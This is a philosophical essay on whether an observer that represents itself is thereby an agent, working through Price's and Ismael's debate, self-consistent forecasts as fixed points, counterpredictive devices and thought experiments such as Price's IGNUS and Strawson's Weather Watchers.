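# Whether an observer that models itself is thereby an agent, and what agency requires

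## The question and the terms it needs

In *The practical arrow* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price asks, "Is a self-referential observer necessarily an agent?" If not, agency requires something more than self-reference. An observer, roughly, finds out how things are. A self-referential observer forms a picture of the world that includes itself. An agent does things because of what it expects to result from them. People observe themselves and act, usually at the same time, so the two are easy to take for a single capacity.

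Suppose Anna and Ben are both invited to a party on Saturday. Anna predicts whether she will go as she would predict a stranger's behaviour. She recalls that she turned up to three of the last ten parties she had agreed to attend, sees that rain is forecast, and puts her chance of going at one in five. If she later notices that she is putting on her coat, she will raise the estimate. Like Anna, Ben has a picture of the world with himself in it. He may consult the same sort of record, such as when he usually tires of parties, but he uses it to work out what going and staying at home would each be like, and then he decides whether to go.

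The dispute took its present form in a single issue of the *Australasian Philosophical Review* (volume 8, number 3, dated 2024). The lead article, *The Open Universe* by the philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael, is about why the future seems open to us when the past seems fixed. Ismael traces the openness to the fact that anyone who describes the universe as a whole is part of it and so has to describe herself too. The journal's *Call for Proposals for Open Peer Commentaries* (2023) lists Price among the invited commentators. He and Peter Menzies had argued in 1993 that human beings have access to the world in two ways, as observers and as agents who can intervene in it, and he asks Ismael whether self-reference reduces the two to one. He thinks it does not, because agency needs a functional organisation that an observer may lack. In her *Author Response to Commentaries*, which went online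 on 28 August 2025, Ismael answers that it depends on what one means by "agent".

Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, face the same question because the usual theories place the agent outside the environment it reasons about, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out. If a theory places the reasoner inside the environment, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does, the reasoner has to predict its own behaviour along with everything else. The theorist then has to explain how predicting that behaviour differs from choosing it.

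### Observers, models and agents

A representation is a state of a system that is about something and can match or fail to match it. The needle of a barometer represents the air pressure. Galileo's belief that the earth moves is about the earth. Philosophers call what he believed, that the earth moves, a proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses his case to explain why: an English speaker today can believe the same thing, though Galileo would have said it in Italian. The letter P conventionally stands for any proposition.

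A world model is a set of representations connected enough that the system can get from some to others, such as from dark clouds to rain or from tracks in the snow to the skier who made them. The self-model is the part of the world model that represents the system itself. It can be very sparse. A chess program that tracks which pieces are its own has the beginnings of one. A self-referential observer in the full sense also represents its own acts of representing, as Anna does if she remembers that she is forecasting and that her forecasts about parties tend to be gloomy.

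Ismael grants that people rarely attend to their inner workings in this way. Someone thinking about what to do usually has other people and her own body in mind, not her own thoughts. But she relies on a connection between those thoughts and what her body will do. Ismael claims that fully spelling out the logic of the person's picture of the situation would reveal self-reference in it. None of this requires consciousness, and Ismael uses robots and computers as examples partly to set that problem aside.

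A mere observer, or spectator, forms representations of the world but does not use them to bring anything about. The word "mere" is needed because agents observe too. Michael Dummett gave the classic example in 1964, when he imagined intelligent trees that watch the world and talk to one another about it but cannot intervene in anything. A spectator can still have effects. A tree casts shade, and a spectator who mutters his predictions may startle the person in the next seat, but he does not use his predictions in order to startle anyone.

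"Agent" needs more care, because Ismael uses the word very broadly. In *The Open Universe*, a rock rolling down a hill and a snowflake melting in the sun are agents with a small "a", simply because some of what happens is something they do. Ants that mark the way to food with pheromones and squirrels that bury nuts for the winter are higher on the scale. Agents with a capital "A", such as human beings, are at the top. They explicitly represent time and consider the traces their actions will leave when choosing what to do.

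Ismael, in her reply, calls the rock's kind of agency "thin". Everything that exists has thin agency, so if Price's question were about that kind, the answer would be a trivial yes. The question is interesting for thick agency, which is choosing what to do in light of expected results, and "agent" without qualification means an agent of this kind. The definition is still somewhat loose, because a creature might fit Ismael's description of intelligent agency, "acting with foresight and letting the expected results guide your actions", without deliberating in anything like the way Ben does. She reads Price as requiring deliberation as well.

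### Being in the world, picturing oneself, and acting on the picture

A system can be part of the world it represents without representing itself, and it can represent itself without acting on what it represents. Ordinary objects have these three properties in different combinations.

| | Is part of the world it represents | Represents itself | Uses its representations to bring something about |
|---|---|---|---|
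| Barometer on a wall | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat that switches a boiler | yes | no | yes, in a minimal way |
| Laptop that records its own temperature in a file nobody opens | yes | yes | no |
| Anna, forecasting whether she will go | yes | yes | not as regards the party |
| Ben, deciding whether to go | yes | yes | yes |

Every row has the same entry in the first column because every representation sits in some physical system. As Carlo Rovelli (2024) stresses in his commentary on Ismael, that is enough to make it part of the world, or "embedded". Even a barometer is embedded, since it is made of brass and hangs in the air it measures. Rovelli also observes that the representation people rely on in daily life evolved as part of a survival mechanism that determines what they do. This is true of animals because of their history, and nothing about barometers implies it. An argument from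 embeddedness to agency therefore needs an additional premise like this one.

The mistake of inferring use from self-representation is harder to notice, because a representation can affect what happens without anyone using it. Anna's gloomy estimate might lower her spirits so much that she stays at home, in which case her forecast has helped to bring about what it predicted. Ismael calls this general phenomenon "interference", where a fact someone tries to represent can't be settled independently of the act of representing it. But Anna did not make the estimate in order to stay at home, nor did she stay at home to make it come true. In a footnote, Ismael says her argument requires a person to be an embodied intelligence whose actions are part of what happens and whose thoughts make a difference to what happens. Anna meets all of these conditions while doing nothing but forecasting.

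If the laptop's temperature record controlled its cooling fan, the laptop would represent itself and act on what it represents. It would then have a "yes" in every column, like Ben, but hardly anyone would call it an agent in the thick sense. It would respond to its current temperature without comparing the temperatures it would have with the fan on and off and picking the one it prefers. The column "uses its representations" therefore covers cases ranging from a switch that trips at a fixed value to a person weighing up two evenings, and much of the difficulty about agency lies in the differences between those cases.

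### Direction of fit

Anna and Ben might both have the words "I'll be at home on Saturday" in their heads but differ in what they would do if the words didn't match the facts. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in 1957, before the idea had the name "direction of fit", as Michael Thompson notes in *Intention* (1998). A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. If both lists have onions but the basket has leeks, the shopper has made a mistake in what he did and corrects it by putting back the leeks, while the detective has made a mistake in what he wrote and corrects his list.

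Beliefs, like the detective's list, have a mind-to-world direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, and it is true or false depending on whether it does. Desires, like the shopper's list, have a world-to-mind direction of fit, which means the world is supposed to match them. A desire is satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false. Suspecting and expecting have the same direction of fit as belief, while wishing and hoping have the same direction as desire.

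The distinction depends on "supposed to," which philosophers have tried to replace with something one could check. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that beliefs and desires differ in function. When someone has a perception with the content that P is false, a belief that P tends to disappear, while a desire that P tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring P about. David Sobel and David Copp argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) that this does not work. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles ahead on a hot day has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. No appearance would shake a man who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, yet his state is still a belief. Conversely, a fair-weather fan who really wants her team to win may stop wanting it as soon as the team starts to lose.

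Such examples may not be decisive, since Smith spoke of tendencies and offered his formula as a rough one. The dilemma that Sobel and Copp build on them, about what counts as a perception in Smith's test, is harder to answer. If the perception includes the belief that P is false, the test uses the notion of belief to explain what belief is. If it is only an appearance that P is false, the person may dismiss it, as the driver does, and then a real belief fails the test. Replacing "tends to" with "ought to" does not obviously help. One version says that beliefs ought to be true whereas desires need only be satisfied, but this assumes the distinction between truth and satisfaction that direction of fit was meant to explain. The other says how beliefs and desires ought to respond to perceptions, which raises the same dilemma about what a perception is.

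If Sobel and Copp are right, we can't use direction of fit to explain from scratch what beliefs and desires are. We can still use it to distinguish Anna's task from Ben's, because we already know which of them is forecasting and which is deciding. The objection matters when someone wants to apply the notion to an unfamiliar system, such as an animal or a machine, by watching how its internal states respond to contrary evidence. A state that persists despite such evidence could be either a goal or a stubborn belief.

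### Enquiry and Decision

Price uses direction of fit in the less ambitious way, to separate two relations that a person can have to the same proposition. He draws them from *General Propositions and Causality*, which Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. Ramsey considers the conditionals people use when they deliberate, such as "If I go to the party, I shall miss the last train." As a bare statement of fact, this means only that the speaker either does not go or misses the train. A bystander could look for evidence about whether each half is true. Ramsey points out that the person deliberating isn't trying to discover whether he will go. He can make that half true or false, and he wants to know what would result from making it true.

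Price calls P an object of Enquiry for someone who is trying to find out whether P, and an object of Decision for someone who takes herself to be able to decide that P, and so to make it the case. In Enquiry she tries to fit her belief to the world, and in Decision she tries to fit the world to her mind.

The same proposition can be an object of Enquiry for one person and of Decision for another, or of each for the same person at different times. The proposition that Ben is at the party on Saturday is an object of Enquiry for the host, who has to count chairs. On Thursday evening it is an object of Decision for Ben. Years later, when he has forgotten and is going through an old diary, it is an object of Enquiry for him too. Price presents both Enquiry and Decision as ways of knowing that P, since someone who has made up her mind ordinarily knows what she is going to do.

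Having desires, however many, is not enough for Decision either. A supporter watching a match on television wants her team to win, and her desire has the world-to-mind direction of fit, but she doesn't take the result to be hers to decide.

In these terms, Price asks, "does adding self-reference to Enquiry get us to Decision?" Anna's forecast is Enquiry with herself as its subject. She could extend it to her habits as a forecaster, then to the effect of this particular forecast on her mood, then to the effect of her knowing about that effect. On Price's view, each addition gives her one more thing to find out. Ismael thinks that if a system's predictions affect its own behaviour, this series reaches a point where more than one prediction would come true if the system made it, so the system is no longer finding something out and its prediction becomes a decision.

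## What happens when a model includes the one who makes it

Something much simpler than Anna can run into trouble when it includes itself in its picture of the world. Ismael introduces the problem with a computer that contains every fact its builders could collect. When someone types in a factual question, the answer appears on a screen. Then someone types, "Is the answer about to appear on the screen 'no'?" The computer will be wrong whether it displays "yes" or "no", because displaying "no" makes "yes" the correct answer, and displaying "yes" makes "no" the correct answer.

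The computer can't display a true answer to this question at this moment, even though the question is an ordinary one about which word will be on a screen. A second computer in the same room could answer it correctly, and the first could do so an hour later if someone asked what it had displayed. Adding facts to the database would not help, and the hardware is working normally.

A programmer could make the computer leave the screen blank whenever it encounters such a question. It would then display nothing false, but it would fail to give the true answer, "no". The gap is also hard to confine to one question. If a camera films the screen and a visitor tells her friends what she read there, then the answer to "Will the film show the word 'no'?" depends on the same display, and so does the answer to a question about what her friends will hear. Ismael sees no general way to isolate the affected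 questions, because which questions are affected depends on how the screen is connected to everything else.

In a footnote to her reply to the commentaries, Ismael adds that a weaker kind of completeness causes no trouble. A system can be complete and accurate "in positive respects", and the difficulty arises only if it must also give a true answer to every yes/no question of fact. For example, if someone asks the computer which word is about to appear, its answer can't be wrong, because whatever word it shows is the word that appears.

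### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

The yes/no question is a case of interference, which Ismael contrasts with two more familiar obstacles to knowledge. In cases of ignorance, there is a fact to know but the observer is badly placed to know it, perhaps because something blocks her view or the thing lies beyond her horizon, and she could move and look again. In cases of disturbance, there is also a fact, but trying to find it out changes the situation. Ismael's examples are opening the fridge to check whether the light is on and letting air out of a bicycle tyre while connecting the gauge. The tyre had a definite pressure before the gauge touched it, and a careful cyclist could correct the reading by estimating how much air had escaped.

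When the question is which word the computer will display on its own screen, there is no earlier reading to recover, because the computer settles the answer by displaying a word. Ismael also compares interference to pushing a floating object away while reaching for it. That comparison seems less apt, because the object had a position before anyone reached for it, just as the tyre had a pressure.

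One might object that if the world is deterministic, there is a fact about the screen all along, and somebody who knew the circuitry could say in advance that the word would be "yes". Ismael reports in her reply that one commentator, Zhu, similarly criticizes her for slipping from an instability in how things appear to an instability in the facts. She answers that representations are part of the world, so one cannot separate appearance from fact as cleanly as the complaint requires. But the computer example alone shows only that no answer the computer displays will match the fact that the display brings about. A bystander whose forecast doesn't affect the screen can be right about it. Interference therefore depends on whose representation one is considering, and Ismael herself calls it a perspectival phenomenon.

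The interference in the original question is negative, because giving an answer makes that answer false. Interference can also be positive, when giving an answer makes it true. If the question had been "Is the word about to appear 'yes'?", the computer would have been right whether it answered "yes" or "no".

Most interference is less direct and works through events in the world. In Ismael's examples, a man's worry about keeping his commitment-shy lover drives her away, and an influential analyst's favourable prediction pushes up a share price. Election forecasts can help or hurt the party that is ahead. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe a "bandwagon effect", where voters move towards the party that is ahead in the polls, and an "underdog effect", where they move towards the one that is behind. They note that researchers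 disagree about how strong the two effects are. Such forecasts usually change the odds of an outcome without settling it, and a forecaster who knows this will want to know whether any forecast would still be accurate after changing the odds.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for some event, and let f(p) be the probability of the event once she has announced p. Her announcement is accurate if

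f(p) = p.

Mathematicians call a value of p that satisfies this equation a fixed point of f. It is a self-consistent forecast, one that is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome.

Suppose a radio station announces every evening the probability that the ring road will jam the next morning. The higher the figure, the more drivers take the train. If the station announces p, let the actual probability of a jam be f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p. An announcement of 0 then leaves the probability at 0.8, while an announcement of 1 lowers it to 0.3. An accurate announcement has to satisfy p = 0.8 - 0.5p, and the only solution is p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53.

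A station that ignored its own influence might announce a probability of 0.8, and the actual probability would drop to 0.4. If it announced 0.4 the following evening, drivers would return to the road and the probability would rise to 0.6. Repeating this gives 0.5, then 0.55, then 0.525, with each error half the size of the one before. The station could also solve the equation and announce 0.53 straight away. A forecast can therefore be accurate even when announcing a higher probability makes the event less likely.

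Suppose a newspaper announces a probability p that a bank will fail this week. Depositors ignore figures below 0.5 but rush to withdraw their money at 0.5 or above, so the actual probability of failure, f(p), is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. An announcement of 0.3 would be inaccurate, because the probability would then be 0.1. But announcements of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate, so a newspaper that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

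For the reverse step, suppose a forecaster announces the chance that the car park at a popular beach will fill up. People set off if they hear that the chance is below 0.5 and stay at home otherwise. Suppose also that f(p), the chance that the car park fills after a forecast of p, is 0.9 for p below 0.5 and 0.1 for p of 0.5 or more. No forecast can then be accurate, however well the forecaster understands the beachgoers, because any forecast below 0.5 makes the true chance 0.9 and any other forecast makes it 0.1.

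A forecast is accurate where the graph of f meets the diagonal, the line on which the announced and resulting probabilities are equal. The graph for the ring road crosses the diagonal once and the graph for the bank meets it twice, but the graph for the beach jumps over it at 0.5. If f is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning that it has no jumps, at least one accurate forecast must exist. This is because the difference f(p) - p cannot be negative at p = 0, since no probability is below 0, and cannot be positive at p = 1, since no probability is above 1. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere.

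This is the one-dimensional case of a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Two papers applied the theorem to social forecasting in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the market price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon studied the influence of polls on elections. The papers opposed the view that social scientists cannot make public predictions that turn out correct. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both papers proved that a correct public prediction exists if the variables are bounded and the functions relating them are continuous.

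Continuity is sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary. In the bank example, f has a jump and still has two fixed points. A fixed point also may not be of much use. If beachgoers changed their minds gradually as the announced figure rose from 0.49 to 0.51, f would fall steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over that range, and 0.5 would be an accurate forecast. But announcing 0.501 would push the real probability down to 0.46.

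The theorem applies to continuous quantities, but votes come in whole numbers. With 1,000 voters, a party's share can only change in steps of 0.001, so the graph can jump over the diagonal. If voters change sides one at a time as the announced share rises, each jump is at most one vote, and some announcement will be wrong by at most that much. Serious failures happen when many people react at the same threshold, as they do at the beach.

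The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the accurate forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole function, including how far people will believe her, because a half-believed forecast has a different effect from a fully believed one. The existence result also has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

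Palacio-Vera's own model lets people revise their expectations after each forecasting error. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as in traffic jams, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, as in bank runs. If there are enough hermits, he finds, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and trusts the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. For example, she may not know whether a bank run is coming and still be right if she announces one. The same condition for a correct public forecast, f(p) = p, appears in work on AI forecasters trained for accuracy, such as *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

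### Predicting from inside

If some public forecasts defeat themselves, a predictor that is part of the world may be unable to predict everything in it. In 1950, Karl Popper argued for limits of this kind within classical physics, in which nothing happens by chance. According to Ismael (2019), *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, he wanted to play down how new the indeterminism of quantum mechanics was. One of his arguments uses Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a calculating machine cannot predict whether it will later be able to settle a question about the consistency of the information it will then hold.

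This argument has a weak point, because an engineer could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message, and its answers would be easy to predict. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism (1999)* sets out Popper's wider claim that nobody can completely predict the growth of knowledge from within the world, because someone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

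Donald MacKay's 1960 argument for what he called the logical indeterminacy of a free choice concerns someone who reads a forecast of his own decision. Suppose a neuroscientist works out from the state of Ben's brain that he will decide to go to a party. MacKay assumes that any change in Ben's beliefs is also a change in his brain, so if Ben reads the forecast and believes it, his brain is no longer in the state she based it on. Onlookers who accept her data ought to accept her forecast, just as they ought to accept an astronomer's date for an eclipse, but Ben need not accept it until he has made up his mind.

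The neuroscientist could allow for the forecast's effect on Ben and look for a forecast that would be correct if he believed it. She might find one, for the same reason that the radio station can find an accurate figure for the ring road. But it would describe Ben's brain as it would be if he believed the forecast, so it would be wrong if he didn't. None of this requires chance events in Ben's brain, and MacKay did not rely on quantum effects, which he thought too small to affect neural mechanisms directly. He thought the argument left room for free choice, but that seems doubtful, because a simple circuit can resist prediction in much the same way.

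Both MacKay's case and the public forecasts depend on someone hearing the forecast. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that the problem remains even if the predictor keeps quiet. He imagined a person who wants to do the opposite of what the predictor expects and who has the same information and ability to calculate. This person could work out the forecast without hearing it, and then defy it. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on human unpredictability*, say the intended conclusion was that predicting such a person is impossible in principle. This conclusion would also hold for a suitable robot, and it would not depend on indeterminism in physics or on any gap in the predictor's knowledge of data and laws.

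Scriven has to assume that the person can finish the predictor's calculation in time to act on it. As Ismael notes, this makes the question who can calculate faster. She avoids that question by requiring the predictor to reveal its forecast to the system it is forecasting. Her counterpredictive device is a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds in the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. A short deterministic program could run it. Even with unlimited time, computing power and information about the past, the predictor can't simulate the box without knowing the box's input, which is the forecast the predictor is trying to compute.

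More knowledge doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the predictor's program prints "green" whenever it fails to find a consistent answer. Anyone who knows this can work out that the box will flash red, and an engineer could store that conclusion in the predictor's memory. But if the predictor then printed "red", the box would flash green, and the prediction would still be wrong. Now suppose the predictor announces a probability of green instead, and the box treats 0.5 or more as a prediction of green. The actual probability of a green flash would be 1 if the announced probability were below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This is an extreme version of the function for the beach.

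### Why this does not refute determinism

The box is puzzling because Ismael's argument assumes determinism. A universe is deterministic if its laws and its complete state at one time fix its state at every later time. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence with complete knowledge of such a state could calculate the whole future. Such an intelligence inside the universe should be able to deduce the colour of the light, but it could not announce the colour correctly to the box.

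Ismael replies that determinism doesn't imply that such an intelligence could exist inside the universe. In Newtonian physics, even a list of everything that has happened so far doesn't determine what happens next unless one adds that the list is complete, because the pull of a body missing from the list could change the outcome. A part of the universe could collect facts forever without establishing that it had them all.

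Special relativity illustrates the point, because nothing travels faster than light. A flash occurring now 200,000 kilometres away could reach the box within a second and affect what it does, but no signal from the flash can have arrived yet. What happens a second from now therefore depends partly on events that no predictor here can have taken into account.

This explains why Laplace's intelligence would have to stand outside the world. We don't need it to explain why the predictor fails with the box, since the predictor with the stored conclusion knew the colour and still could not announce it. Ismael also treats the two points separately. She argues that however much information the predictor has, it cannot calculate the outcome correctly without taking its own prediction into account.

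In a preprint, Izolda Takács draws a much stronger conclusion from the paradox, that determinism contradicts itself. This doesn't follow, because determinism claims that the laws and past states fix what happens, and they can fix both the predictor's printout and the flash that proves it wrong. Someone who watches the experiment without feeding anything into the box can predict both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* makes a related point about why determinism alarms people. They worry that the distant past fixes what they do, whether or not any demon could predict it.

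An observer inside the world may thus be unable to complete her description of it truthfully, even in a world without chance, as with the screen and the box. In other cases, such as the bank, she could complete it in several ways, any of which would turn out accurate. Neither result depends on goals or choice. The box has no goals and flashes the other colour because of its wiring, and 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate forecasts for the bank even if a printer with no preferences issued them. Ismael therefore needs a further argument to get from several self-consistent answers to a decision.

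## Whether self-reference alone makes an agent

Ismael never lists the premises of this further argument, but one can assemble them from her lead article and her reply to the commentaries. Put as boldly as possible, the argument runs:

1. The observer is part of the world it represents.
2. Its acts of representing are therefore among the events that a complete representation of that world would cover.
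3. Those acts have effects, including effects on what the observer itself goes on to do.
4. So for some questions about the observer's future, more than one answer would turn out true if the observer gave it.
5. Truth can't select one of these answers, because each of them would be true.
6. The observer therefore has to settle the matter itself.
7. To settle in this way what one will do is to decide it.

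Where several answers are consistent, Ismael writes, "the prediction becomes a decision".

She does not claim that self-reference alone turns an observer into an agent. Her account also relies on the thermodynamic gradient, the rise of entropy (roughly, disorder) from a very low level in the distant past, which is why footprints appear on a beach after someone walks across it and not before. But Price points to passages in which she seems to treat self-reference as all an observer needs to become an agent, and examining that bolder claim lets us see how much self-reference contributes by itself.

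Hardly anyone would dispute the first two premises, and the third is true of people. The fourth doesn't follow from the third, since the forecast for the ring road affected the drivers and still had only one accurate value. Ismael supports the fourth premise with a special case, the question of what one is going to decide. Suppose Ben will decide at noon whether to go to the party. At noon, "I will decide to go" amounts to "I decide to go", so it makes itself true, and "I will decide to stay at home" would also have made itself true.

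Ismael supports the fifth premise with a point about evidence. Ben's mood, hunger or lack of willpower may affect what he does regardless of what he decides, as when people decide to stop gambling but carry on. The rest of his history affects what he does only through his decision. Once he has decided, evidence about how he was likely to decide doesn't help him predict any better what he will do. Probability theorists say that the decision "screens off" that evidence. Ismael concludes that Ben can ignore it while he is deciding, because he can't get the answer wrong.

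### A program that watches chess and a program that plays it

In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, Rovelli imagines a deterministic computer that explores many continuations of a chess game before it moves. He thinks the future is literally open for this computer, because its representation of the game contains many possible futures and its exploration of them helps determine which one occurs. He grants that an outside observer with enough data could, in principle, explain the whole process from the laws of physics.

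Ismael develops the example by comparing two tasks for a program that normally plays White. The first is to calculate how somebody else's game will go, which it can do straight through to the end, even if White in that game is a copy of the same program started in the same state. The second is to calculate how its own game will go. At the first move, it reaches a branch that depends on its own decision. White has twenty legal first moves, and for each of them, "I decide to play this one" would make itself true. The chosen pawn or knight will then move, provided the link between decision and action works, which Ismael notes is no more certain for one's own decisions than for anyone else's.

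The program can't get round this by calculating further ahead, because its second move will depend on Black's reply, and that reply will depend on a first move White hasn't made yet. Each player has to decide, wait for the other's move, and then decide again. Ismael adds that the two players ought to have different expectations even though they have the same information about the board. Black predicts White's moves from past regularities and corrects wrong guesses, but it uses its deliberations to steer the game rather than predicting its own moves in the same way.

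The program could predict its opening move by running a copy of itself on the opening position and seeing which move the copy makes. If the program is deterministic and uses the same routine when it plays, the prediction will be correct. But the program chooses its moves by running that routine, so it would only be deciding twice.

The objection does draw attention to that routine. The program picks one of twenty self-consistent answers by scoring the positions that the moves lead to and taking the best. Suppose an engineer replaces the scoring with a rule that takes the first legal move in alphabetical order. Asked for its next move, the program displays "a3" and moves the pawn in front of its left-hand rook one square. The answer is about the program itself and is true, as nineteen other answers would have been. But the program selected a3 without evaluating the position it led to. Self-reference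 and positive interference are the same before and after the engineer's change. The change removed the comparison of results, which was built into the original example from the start.

### Trees, angels and the IGNUS

The alphabetical program hardly counts as an observer, since it contains little information besides a list of moves. Dummett's intelligent trees have much richer minds. Dummett, whom Price quotes, used them to ask whether creatures that never act could have a concept of cause. He thought they could, because they could still look for explanations, though their concept would differ from ours. He imagined them watching a world that runs backwards, in which a sapling shrinks to a pip, an apple forms around the pip, and the apple rolls along the ground, bounces and leaps up to a bough. Nothing earlier would explain why the apple started rolling when it did, so the trees would have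 to explain events by what came afterwards.

A tree of this kind could easily observe itself too. It might recall that it expected frost last night, that no frost came, and that it expects frost too often. It would then be a better informed spectator, but no more able to do anything about the apples.

The trees have two weaknesses as a counterexample to the argument, though. Their thoughts have no effect on the events they watch, so they don't satisfy the third premise, and a defender can say the argument doesn't apply to them. They also talk to one another. A tree that warns its neighbour of frost changes what the neighbour believes, and if it speaks in order to do so, it is acting.

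Price sets the trees aside for a different reason: a tree's behaviour gives an observer so little to predict. He turns to the invisible angels who watch over Berlin in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. They comfort people in trouble, and one falls in love with a trapeze artist. Price removes these attachments and builds his own version of the angels in steps.

At first the angels only catalogue what happens in Berlin. The future often surprises them, but they have no wishes about it. Then each angel sits on the shoulder of one Berliner and tries to predict what she will do. Price next supposes that an angel's presence unsettles some Berliners, so that predicting their behaviour changes it in ways the angel cannot foresee. This interference, in Ismael's sense, makes the angel's predictions less reliable, but the angel still has no preferences about what its Berliner does and still corrects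 its beliefs to fit her behaviour.

In the last step, Price imagines a mind that is related to its own body as one of these angels is to its Berliner. The physicist James Hartle uses the term IGUS for an information gathering and utilising system, such as a squirrel that remembers where it buried its nuts and goes back to dig them up. Price's imagined mind gathers information but doesn't utilise it, so he calls it an IGNUS. It has a human range of behaviour to observe, and its predictions disturb that behaviour. Price suggests that people who know what severe depression feels like can get close to imagining it.

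Price uses the IGNUS to show where agency enters Ismael's account. Ismael says that someone should expect footprints if she walks across a sandy beach. An IGNUS can make the same prediction about its own body. Ismael then says that an intelligent agent will use such knowledge to choose actions based on their expected results. An IGNUS can't do this, because it doesn't choose. Price thinks Ismael has presupposed the step from observer to agent. He doesn't call this an error, but he wants her to acknowledge it.

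### Settling an answer without choosing it

Price's version of the example does not quite fit the argument either. His angels upset their Berliners unpredictably, so no prediction reliably makes itself true, and the fourth premise requires several that would. But the example is easy to adapt. Suppose a Berliner called Clara either walks to work or takes the tram, and unknowingly always does what her angel predicts. Whichever of the two the angel predicted would then come true. The angel, who hasn't noticed its influence, recalls that Clara walked on most days last month, predicts that she will walk today, and is right.

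The angel's prediction determined how Clara would get to work, and habit determined the prediction. If the angel had drawn its predictions by lot, chance would have determined the prediction instead. Either way, the angel did not decide that Clara should walk. Similarly, a mind that predicts what its own body will do might not be deciding what the body does, if the body did whatever the mind predicted and the mind had no preference about what it did.

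The step from the sixth premise to the seventh fails because "settle" has two meanings. If it only means that the observer's answer fixes the outcome, the sixth premise is true of the angel, but the seventh is false, since something can fix an outcome without deciding on it. If "settle" means "choose", the seventh premise is true, but the sixth doesn't follow from the fact that truth leaves the question open.

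Once the angel notices what it is doing, it knows that either prediction would be right. If it predicts a walk for Clara because the exercise would do her good, it is choosing what happens for the sake of a result, which makes it an agent. Its concern for Clara made the difference, because an angel without that concern could know all the same facts about itself and still leave the prediction to habit.

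Suppose the angel doesn't care how Clara travels and only wants an accurate prediction on record. One could argue that it already acts when it picks one. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins has no reason to prefer that tin, but she still takes it in order to have soup, and the angel picks a prediction in order to be right. This seems correct for an angel that compares how accurate possible predictions would be and adopts one on that basis. Such an angel is an agent with respect to its own thoughts. Price can accept this, because he denies only that his angels have agency in the material world.

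Most predictions, however, are not chosen from a set of alternatives. Someone who hears thunder expects rain without considering what else she might expect. If all of an angel's predictions form this way, it has no procedure for selecting one over another, and merely learning that the predictions are its own would not give it one.

### Whether there could be a pure observer

These counterexamples assume that something could have a picture of the world without being an agent, which a defender of the argument might deny. A well-known case from the philosopher Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* bears on the question. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground of their planet. They think, feel and take a passionate interest in the weather, but they cannot move or make sounds, and they have no disposition to behave in any way.

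Strawson argued against the view that wanting something is just being disposed to act to get it. A Weather Watcher can long for the clouds to part without having any such disposition. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks the story succeeds against that view, but he questions Strawson's own proposal, which ties wanting to experiences of pleasure and displeasure.

Even so, the Weather Watchers may not be pure observers. Milligan notes in *Whimsical Desires* that when Strawson separates desire from action, he means overt public behaviour. A Weather Watcher might still deliberately do sums in its head or turn its attention from one cloud to another. An observer with no agency at all would have to be more passive, with thoughts that came to it involuntarily.

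Some philosophers deny that the Weather Watchers want anything. Döring and Eker hold that a creature desires something only if there is at least one kind of act it doesn't regard as useless for bringing it about. On this view, a Weather Watcher that knew its own situation could enjoy sunshine but not want it. The requirement seems too strong, because a supporter watching a match on television can want her team to win while being quite sure that nothing she does will help.

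Another defence of the link between desire and action is that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. Milligan warns that this makes the link trivial, because if "would act if able" counts as a disposition to act, anyone with a desire automatically has the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of desire describes theories with a less demanding link, on which a desire need not dispose anyone to act, but its function is to bring about its own satisfaction. A Weather Watcher's longing might have that function if its ancestors could walk to sunnier places, but it is harder to see how it could if nothing of its kind had ever moved.

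Price's angels have no desires about the material world, so none of this is a direct objection to them. But they need beliefs, and on some accounts belief depends on action too. Ramsey, in the paper from which Price takes the distinction between Enquiry and Decision, compares a belief to a map by which we steer. Rovelli holds that purpose is what originally distinguishes meaningful knowledge from mere physical correlation, and that organisms have purposes because of how they evolved. A tree's rings correlate with past rainfall, though the tree knows nothing about rainfall. If an IGNUS has no purposes, someone might ask why its inner states are beliefs about Berlin and not something more like tree rings.

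This objection is more serious than the ones about desire because, if correct, it would rule out spectators altogether. But the purpose may not have to be the observer's own. An automatic weather station's readings are about the weather because engineers built it to inform meteorologists, even though the station itself does nothing with them. Observation might then require that some agents exist, but not that every observer be one.

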